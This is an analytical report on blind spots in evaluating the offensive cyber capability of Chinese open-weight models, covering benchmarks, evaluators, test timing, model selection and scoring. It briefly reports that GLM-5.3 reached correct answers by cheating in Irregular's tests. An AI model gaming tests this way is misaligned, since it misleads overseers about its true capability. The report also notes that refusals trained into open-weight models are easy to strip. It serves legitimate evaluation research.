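# Blind spots in assessing the offensive cyber capability of non-Western open-weight AI models

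## What is measured, and how a measurement can miss

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, whereas a closed model is reachable only through interfaces that its developer controls, such as a chat application. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and governments and private firms now test how well these models can attack computer systems. The results usually reach the public as the number of test points or months by which these models trail American closed models.

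"Non-Western" here means the developer is based outside North America, Europe and their close partners, and in practice nearly all such models are Chinese. Critics and officials disagree about how far to trust comparisons involving these models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning covers far more than hacking skill, but it raises the possibility that standard tests understate these models' hacking ability. Scores can also overstate a model's ability.

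### Open weights and the timing of tests

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they encode what it can do. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from strictly open-source AI, which requires the developer to publish the training data and code as well. Most models called open do not meet that standard, but the weights are enough to run or alter a model. Some developers attach a licence. According to TechInformed, the Chinese company Moonshot AI permits use, modification and distribution of its Kimi K3 model but asks certain commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement. Such terms matter to businesses but do little to restrain criminals.

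Open weights have advantages, several of which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out in its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. They can also adapt it to a particular task, and nobody else can change or withdraw their copy.

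The same independence takes away most of a developer's means of control. A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and ban abusive accounts. It can't enforce these system-level safeguards once the model runs on someone else's server. Only model-level safeguards remain, meaning refusals trained into the model, and AISI considers these often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. De Gregorio adds that investigators will struggle to trace an attack to a privately run model, since its use leaves no record with the developer.

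The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model, because copies spread. Suppose an evaluator discovers, three months after release, that a closed model is much better at hacking than anyone thought. The developer can tighten the filters or restrict access the same week. If the model is open-weight, the discovery comes too late to change the model, and only the defenders of computer systems can still act on it. Testing an open-weight model is therefore most useful before the weights are released, and becomes less useful fairly quickly afterwards.

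The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. AISI treats this as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use it to find and repair weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. If a test underrates the open-weight model, defenders will believe they have more time than they do.

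Some Chinese developers leave a short interval in which outsiders can use a model but not yet download it. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services in October 2026, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In August, another Chinese company, Z.ai, had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These intervals allow testing before the weights are released, but the developer alone decides how long they last.

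### What the tests ask a model to do

Offensive cyber capability is how well a model can find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and carry an attack through. These skills are separable, although an attacker needs both to find a weakness and to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, such as reading source code for a line that could corrupt a computer's memory, from exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into unauthorised behaviour.

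Evaluators mostly rely on three kinds of test. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that a model solves by finding a hidden string of characters. Each puzzle isolates one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and a computer can mark it by checking the string. AISI sorts its short tasks into four levels of difficulty, from tasks suited to a technically literate novice to tasks that require a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

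In an exploit-development test, the evaluator gives the model software with a known flaw and asks it to build a working exploit. The evaluator may give partial credit for making the program crash and full credit for arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Two models that both fall short of full credit can therefore receive different scores.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete a chain of attack steps, each dependent on the one before. AISI's best-known range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score is usually the average number of steps that a model completes. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill needed for the next step, or it may have failed to keep track of a long task. AISI points out that the step count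 alone does not show which.

The same model can look strong on one kind of test and weak on another. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved some demanding bounded tasks but none of the multi-stage scenarios. Two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had rated it level with leading US models at security investigation and vulnerability discovery, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These results need not conflict, because the firms measured different things, and there is no single answer to how good a model is at hacking. Vulnerability discovery is also the skill that public tests cover worst. On every test of discovery in source code that Epoch AI found, the best models were already close to the maximum score, so these tests can no longer be used to distinguish between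 strong models.

### The evaluators and the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. Its reports on Chinese models cover capabilities, security and safeguards, and compare each model with earlier American and Chinese ones on a common scale. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it controls, where its staff could choose the settings. AISI, which has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, has concentrated on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. CAISI and AISI worked together on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute has begun similar work and published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's exploit development on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超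 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular, a private AI security research firm, builds its own tests and runs them on models from many developers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers its work on GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead collected about fifteen cyber tests and combined their published scores into one index. For several of these tests, the scores come only from documents in which US developers report on their own models, so a Chinese model has no score unless one of those developers decides to test it.

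OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, publish cyber results for their own models with their major releases, but CAISI noted that Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2. Developers also test each other's models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined the Z.ai model on behalf of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Readers can check Anthropic's assessment against the one CAISI published of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier.

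Four Chinese model families matter most in this literature: GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Kimi from Moonshot AI, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. Evaluators mainly compare them with closed American models, namely Anthropic's Claude (including Opus and Mythos), OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

### Four senses of "undertested"

Calling a model undertested can mean that nobody has tested it, that somebody tested it late, that the test covered too few tasks, or that the tester did not elicit its best performance. These problems have quite different consequences.

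An assessment can miss a model's capability because nobody tested the model. AISI chose the two open-weight models in its July 2026 comparison because each was a candidate to lead the field when it was released. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but it leaves lower-ranked models without a public result from AISI.

An accurate test can still be of little use if it comes late. CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after the model's release in November 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the published assessment described the company's newest model for only four weeks. These delays matter more because the field is moving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could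 complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

A result is uncertain when it is based on too few tasks, and Kimi K3 is the clearest case. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before Moonshot released the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on one set of 41 exploit-development tasks, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. A narrow test can underrate a model whose strengths lie elsewhere, or overrate one that happens to be good at the tasks tested.

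The remaining complaint concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A bare model only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a working loop. It also needs a token budget, the amount of text it may read and write before the evaluator stops the attempt. A clumsy harness, a small budget or an unsuitable prompt will lower a capable model's score. In an example from outside cyber testing, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI ran it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

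Incomplete elicitation, unlike delay or a narrow choice of tasks, always lowers a score. But it affects closed models too, and it distorts a comparison only if evaluators elicit less of one group's capability than of the other's.

### Low scores and underestimates

A low score is not in itself an underestimate. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, and then the test has worked. A developer may even intend the failure. Moonshot cut hacking-related training data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and a poor result for that model could simply have meant that the cut had worked. (AISI's later tests gave no such result: in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges.)

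Whether a score is too low or too high depends on what it is supposed to estimate. For threat assessment the natural target is the capability that an able attacker could reach with the model, meaning someone with the skill, time and money to set it up well. With open weights such a person can also retrain the model, so the target may lie above anything the released version can do. The relation can be written as

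M = C − E + L

where M is the measured score, C is the capability an able attacker could reach, E is what elicitation missed, and L is what leaked or over-practised test material added. Material leaks when test questions or their solutions end up in a model's training data. Over-practice is subtler: a developer trains so heavily on problems that resemble a well-known test that the score rises faster than the general skill. Cheating works in the same direction if the graders do not catch it, and GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers that way in tests by Irregular, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

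The score is too low when E is larger than L and too high when L is larger than E. It can also be right by accident, when two large errors cancel.

Most headlines concern a gap between two models, and there the errors on both sides count:

measured gap = real gap + (E of the open model − E of the closed model) + (L of the closed model − L of the open model)

In this invented example, a closed model solves 60 of 100 tasks and an open-weight model solves 40. The measured gap is 20 tasks in every row below.

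| What happened in testing | Closed model, attainable | Open-weight model, attainable | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error on either side | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Elicitation missed 5 tasks for the closed model and 15 for the open-weight model | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Leaked material added 10 tasks to the open-weight model's score | 60 | 30 | 30 |

An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases using the two scores alone and has to check for each error separately. Rerunning the model with a better harness or a larger budget gives some idea of E, although a score that doesn't rise may only mean that nobody has found the right setup yet. The usual check for L is a set of new, private tasks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between two recent Claude models on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it did significantly worse than an older Claude. This suggests that the public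 scores were inflated but doesn't prove it, because the private test also involved a different kind of programming.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capability. It added that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what such models can do, because its staff had not tuned the setup to them. "Slightly" is AISI's judgement of the size of E, which it did not quantify.

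## Which models are tested, by whom and how soon

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). Since then it has mostly reported on one Chinese model at a time, usually the newest contender for the lead. AISI, private security firms and individual researchers have also published results, sometimes before CAISI. For example, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, three days after *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reported the model's results in ten simulated break-ins.

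The table lists the main public results. All the models come from developers in China.

| Model | Released | Tester | Result published | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | At least 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Lebovic | 28 April 2026 | 1 |
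| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Graphistry and Semgrep, reported by Axios | By 25 June 2026 | 1 each |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 17 July 2026 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Irregular | 2026 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | June and April 2026 | AISI | July 2026 | A set of short tasks, plus cyber ranges |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | 2 |
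| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | Irregular, reported by AsiaOne | By 29 October 2026 | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | AISI | 8 December 2026 | At least 3 cyber ranges |

The list is incomplete. CAISI, Anthropic and Japan's AI Safety Institute have also published assessments of GLM-5.3. The table omits work by Chinese research bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It also omits open-weight models from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Russia, so readers can't use it to judge how well those models are tested. CAISI's trend charts don't cover models from those countries either, as they have only one line for the United States and one for China.

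Evaluators also test more models than they write about. CAISI placed 35 models on a common scale for a chart in its May report. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored about 200 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Today. That gap means its odds of solving a given task were roughly a third of DeepSeek's. AISI internally tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and published the overall lag it found, but not the scores of individual models. The governments concerned may therefore know a model well even if there is no public report on it. But outsiders can't check unpublished results, and companies can't use them to decide how urgently to repair their systems.

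### How long the results take

CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking took 36 days in all. The joint test of Kimi K3 took only seven days. Its result is the only government one in the table that appeared before the model's weights, four days ahead of the release date Moonshot had announced for them. The press reported Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 eleven weeks after Z.ai announced the model and about two months after the weights came out.

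Private testers can be quicker. Graphistry and Semgrep both finished testing GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, three weeks before CAISI published. But fast results tend to be narrow. Each firm looked at the kind of security work it cares about, and the seven-day test of Kimi K3 covered only part of what the two institutes normally run.

How much does a month matter? AISI's February estimate, that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, allows a rough answer. Over a delay of d months, task length grows by a factor of

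2^(d / 4.7)

which comes to about 16% for the 31 days between GLM-5.2's release and CAISI's publication, and about 45% for the eleven weeks in the case of GLM-5.3. The estimate describes the leading models, which are closed, so it is only a loose guide to how fast open-weight models improve. It does suggest that a delay of a few weeks makes a result somewhat stale without making it worthless.

### CAISI's evaluations of 2025

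CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives cyber scores for that model, the three DeepSeek models and three American models. Two of the American models are closed, and the third, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. CAISI used two public tests: CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. The figures are CAISI's reported percentages of tasks solved.

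| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI concluded that all the Chinese models trailed the leading American ones, and that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table clearly supports the first conclusion if the comparison is with GPT-5. Support for the second depends on the benchmark, because Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13.8 percentage points more of CVE-Bench than V3.1 did but the same share of Cybench.

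The comparison with gpt-oss is even more sensitive to the choice of test. Kimi K2 Thinking was 8.3 points ahead on CVE-Bench and 9.5 points behind on Cybench, so the two models' average scores were almost identical (45.3 and 45.9). An evaluator who ran only CVE-Bench would have reported that a Chinese model led the open-weight field in hacking, while running only Cybench would have led to the opposite conclusion. Results for American models also vary by test. Opus 4 was a point ahead of GPT-5 on one and almost 27 points behind on the other. A single cyber test can therefore settle little, but five months later CAISI had only one for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

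Some readers distrusted the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation for political reasons. Winsome Marketing's *The DeepSeek Report* (2025) noted that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had promoted the evaluation as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", and argued that its language and timing made it impossible to read as a purely technical document. The article, from a marketing firm's blog, offers no evidence of an error in the scores and grants that the findings may be right. Its point about timing is weak because it refers to an "election season" in a year without a federal general election.

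CAISI's incentives are still a reasonable concern, because it is part of the Commerce Department and could choose tests that favour the conclusion the Commerce Secretary wants. That pressure could push scores up as well as down, since an official who wants tighter controls on China could use an alarming result.

CAISI's later practice partly addresses this. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them based on results. Outside tests of GLM-5.2 are more persuasive than such assurances. CAISI, AISI and Irregular each tested the model, and all three placed it near Claude Opus 4.6 on at least some of their tests. This is good evidence that CAISI did not mark GLM-5.2 down for political reasons, but it can't validate the 2025 scores, which came from other models and tests.

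### Gaps in the record of tested models

An official evaluation of a model can include very little cyber testing. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, but only one benchmark tested cyber capability. CAISI built that benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% on it, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

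Even that 32% is partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on a subset of the challenges and estimated its full score using a statistical model that assigns every AI model one level of ability and every task one level of difficulty. The method estimates a model's ability from the tasks it has attempted, then uses that to predict how often it would solve the others. This is a sensible way to save computing time, and it works well if ability at one sort of puzzle predicts ability at the rest. But if a model is unusually good at cryptography and the subset contains few cryptography tasks, the prediction would miss that strength. A subset could also overrepresent a model's strengths and inflate its score, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

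The gap widened in July, when CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models on two current cyber benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, which tests exploit development. CAISI lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's ExploitBench score as "N/A" without giving a reason. The model's CTF-Archive-Diamond score is the same imputed 32, shown without the error margin that accompanies every measured cyber score in the table. The American models in the table have measured scores on both benchmarks. CAISI's comparison of that summer's two leading Chinese open-weight models therefore rests on one puzzle set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which only one of them had completed.

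CAISI tested other models for different purposes. The GLM-5.2 report includes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in its tests of security and safeguards but not in its table of capability scores. In the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B for political censorship but gave no cyber score. A reader who sees Qwen or Kimi K2.6 named in a CAISI report could easily assume that CAISI had also published cyber scores for them.

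### Choosing only the likely leader

AISI selected its two models in July as candidates for the lead, and CAISI applies a similar rule to its trend lines. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fits the lines only to frontier models, and it counts a model as frontier only if its estimated ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country.

There are good reasons to work this way. Each evaluation takes staff time and a good deal of hardware, and for someone asking what the most capable attacker could do, the strongest model is the one that matters. If the evaluator picks correctly, weaker models add nothing to the answer. The trouble comes when the pick is wrong, because the frontier that an evaluator reports is a maximum over the models it has tested:

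strongest tested model ≤ strongest released model

If scores were exact, leaving out an open-weight model could only lower the highest reported score for such models or leave it unchanged, so omissions make open-weight models as a group look weaker than they are. But scores contain some error, which creates a smaller bias the other way. Among several closely matched models, the one with the top score has probably had some luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability.

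CAISI may have picked the wrong model to evaluate in spring 2026. It described DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, an overall judgement covering five fields. In Lebovic's ten scenarios, V4 Pro was weaker at autonomous hacking than GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had released a little earlier. GLM-5.1 had also beaten Claude Opus 4.6 in ten such scenarios, according to Dual Use's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but not GLM-5.1. If Lebovic is right, the US government published no report on the best open-weight hacking model available that April.

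Ten scenarios are weak evidence for that conclusion. The testers built them from flaws they had found themselves, one of which had allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The scenarios are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents others from repeating the test. Any mistake was also short-lived, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and both governments tested it. Still, the episode shows why it is risky to choose models for a cyber test by their general ranking.

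Lebovic's article raises a problem that better selection would not solve. V4 Pro approached the scenarios differently from GLM-5.1, and he concluded that the two together gave attackers more than either did alone. The logic is simple. If one model solves tasks A and B and another solves B and C, someone who runs both can solve all three, although each model's score is two. Official evaluators report one model at a time. A second-placed model with unusual strengths can therefore add to the threat without ever becoming a candidate for the lead. (Closed models can be combined too, but their developers can monitor accounts and ban them.)

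Smaller models are the most obvious omission. A criminal can run one on cheaper equipment and afford many more attempts. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its best-known cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a weaker model can be attractive to an attacker with many poorly defended targets. Size is also a poor guide to skill. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, by Irregular's count, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Yet GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 completed none. GLM-5.3 was Z.ai's new flagship and is not small in absolute terms, so the case shows only that evaluators cannot safely skip a model because it has fewer parameters than the last one they tested.

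Testing can also miss specialised variants and quick successors. Moonshot AI lists Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code as well as K3. Lawfare reported that a separate group tested K2.5 soon after its release in January 2026 and found it competitive on structured cyber tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. K2.7 Code, a programming variant, has no entry in the table of public results above, although programming skill is useful for writing exploits.

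An update can greatly change a model's hacking ability even when its name barely changes. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a revision of R1 released about four months after the original, solved 35.5% of Cybench in CAISI's tests, compared with 16.7% for the original. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a model after its main training. That took about three months. An evaluator who treated either update as a minor release would have missed a large change, but CAISI scored both versions of R1, and AISI tested K3.1 Pro about five weeks after its weights were due.

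Selection by capability also ignores how many people use a model. CAISI compared downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first month after each model's release. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Skilled attackers will presumably seek out the strongest model regardless of its popularity, but less skilled ones may use whatever is familiar and well documented. A widely used model is therefore worth testing to estimate the threat from less skilled attackers, even if it is no longer the most capable.

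### Access before and after release

The White House reviews certain closed American models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework, which reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers of closed models can also give evaluators versions that the public cannot use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

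Chinese developers have offered evaluators less early access, but they have offered some. Moonshot's K3 was available for a partial test before its weights were released. AISI said at the time that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once anyone could download it, so the early access did not replace a full evaluation. During its two-week delay for GLM-5.3, Z.ai had the model evaluated by what the DeepLearning.AI article calls vetted security partners.

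After release, open-weight models become easier to test than closed ones. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Testers outside government can do the same, which they often can't do with a closed model. The Next Web reported that when the nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, the Chinese model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Private researchers therefore often test closed models less thoroughly. Unless they leave a closed model out of the comparison, its incomplete score would make the gap between the models look smaller than it is.

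New tests may cover American models first, but the delay for other models can be short. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, for OpenAI models only, and said it expected to test other developers' models later. A week after that, it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to complete its hardest range.

Developers fill some of the remaining gaps themselves, as Anthropic did with its assessment of GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2 but published two for GLM-5.3, on the public cyber benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company ran the 41 ExploitBench tasks across three revisions. Its "coverage" figure counts any capability the model reached in any of the three, and a separate figure gives the average. The coverage figure will normally be higher, so a reader who compares it with another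 evaluator's average will overrate GLM-5.3.

Chinese regulation may do little to encourage cyber testing. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Chinese developers that publish cyber scores may therefore do so mainly for customers and foreign critics, and they can choose which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro did not include results for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark on which the model did badly when CAISI tested it.

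## What the tests contain and what they leave out

The measured gap between a Chinese model and its American rivals depends on what the test requires. In July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, its set of hacking puzzles, and at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4% and 38.1%. GLM-5.2 reached about four-fifths of the American model's score on the puzzles but little more than half on exploit development.

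The table summarises the main tests, as Epoch AI, CAISI, AISI and some of the tests' developers describe them.

| Test | Material | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four competitions | Finding the hidden string |
| CTF-Archive | 285 difficult puzzles from a platform built at Arizona State University | Finding the hidden string |
| AISI's narrow tasks | 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty | Solving the task |
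| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Achieving any one of eight kinds of damage |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | Crashing the flawed version but not the repaired one |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Up to 16 separate capabilities per flaw |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | Running code of the attacker's choice |
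| The Last Ones | A simulated company network of about 20 machines | Each of 32 attack steps |
| CyScenarioBench | Private multi-stage attack scenarios | Completing a whole scenario |

### Puzzles and web applications

CAISI now treats Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical. It leaves them out of its tables of current scores but still uses their older results in the statistical model behind its trend charts. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score on Cybench, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

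AISI uses 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to keep results comparable over time. Eighteen suit a technically literate novice, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and only eight an expert. A single expert task changes the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points, so the estimate is least precise at the level where the threat is greatest. Using only 70 tasks does not seem to have distorted the comparison between open-weight and closed models, since the open-weight models matched the same closed ones when AISI ran all 96 tasks with a much larger token budget.

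A capture-the-flag puzzle is designed to have a solution, but a real network may have no usable weakness, or one that nobody has described before. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 research papers, cautions that these puzzles may not fully represent real penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems. A model that is very good at puzzles could therefore look more dangerous than it is, particularly if its training data included published solutions.

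A model passes a CVE-Bench task if, for example, it reads files it should not have access to. Evaluators run the test differently. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. A difference between OpenAI's figure for its own model and another evaluator's figure for a Chinese model may therefore come from the instructions the models were given.

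### From a crash to control of a program

In CyberGym, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a past flaw, and must write an input that makes the program crash. The evaluator then runs the same input on the repaired version, which should not crash, to check that the input triggers the described flaw.

Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that a crash is a low bar. Crashing a browser is a nuisance, but running their own code inside it can give attackers a way into the computer. The test gives credit for the stages in between. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 "flags", grouped into five stages.

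The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts. V8's sandbox confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 are Chinese.

| Stage (number of flags) | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code (2) | 38 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
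| Triggers the flaw (3) | 13 | 16 | 6 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Manipulates memory inside the sandbox (4) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Gains access outside the sandbox (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Takes control of the program (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

In Lee and Brumley's test, Kimi K2.6 scored two-thirds as much as Opus 4.7 at triggering flaws, but at the next stage it scored zero and Opus 4.7 scored 12. Crash-based tests, which stop at triggering the flaw, can therefore make Chinese models look closer to American ones at building exploits than they are. They can also rank the Chinese models in the wrong order, because Kimi K2.6 triggered more flaws than GLM-5.1 but only GLM-5.1 got any further.

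CAISI scores ExploitBench differently, as the percentage of all available flags that a model captures. This gives some credit for very little. The model has the patch, which shows where the faulty code is, and Lee and Brumley regard reaching that code as a floor rather than an achievement. But it earns two flags out of 16, or 12.5%. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw and both models reach the faulty code every time, the scores above that floor are

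GLM-5.2: 21.4 − 12.5 = 8.9

Opus 4.8: 38.1 − 12.5 = 25.6

By this calculation, GLM-5.2's score is about a third of Opus 4.8's, compared with half using the published percentages. The gap in points stays the same.

Another rule could put weaker models at a disadvantage. Lee and Brumley's version credits a model with an exploit only if the exploit succeeds in three rounds, each with a different memory layout. They acknowledge that this undercredits exploits that work only some of the time. An unreliable exploit may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

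ExploitBench also leaves out much of what an attacker has to do, such as finding the flaw, evading security software and keeping access after breaking in. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

### One browser engine

ExploitBench was the only current test of exploit development that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI also based their estimate for Kimi K3 on it. The evaluators have thus used results on a single piece of software, V8, as a measure of exploit development in general.

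V8 is an unusually hard target. Google has hardened it for years and offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given flaw, even one it has already repaired. A low score on V8 is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do to a badly maintained web shop. The targets in Lebovic's ten scenarios included a storefront, a camera and a content management system, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, beat Claude Opus 4.6 in scenarios of this kind. On V8, GLM-5.1 triggered about half as many flaws as Opus 4.7. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.7 is a later model than 4.6, but it suggests that the choice of target affects the results.

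Even within V8, results varied greatly with the type of flaw. Several publicly available models made progress with flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a browser, but none managed to manipulate memory through flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. With this much variation inside one program, there is little reason to assume the results carry over to an operating system or a router.

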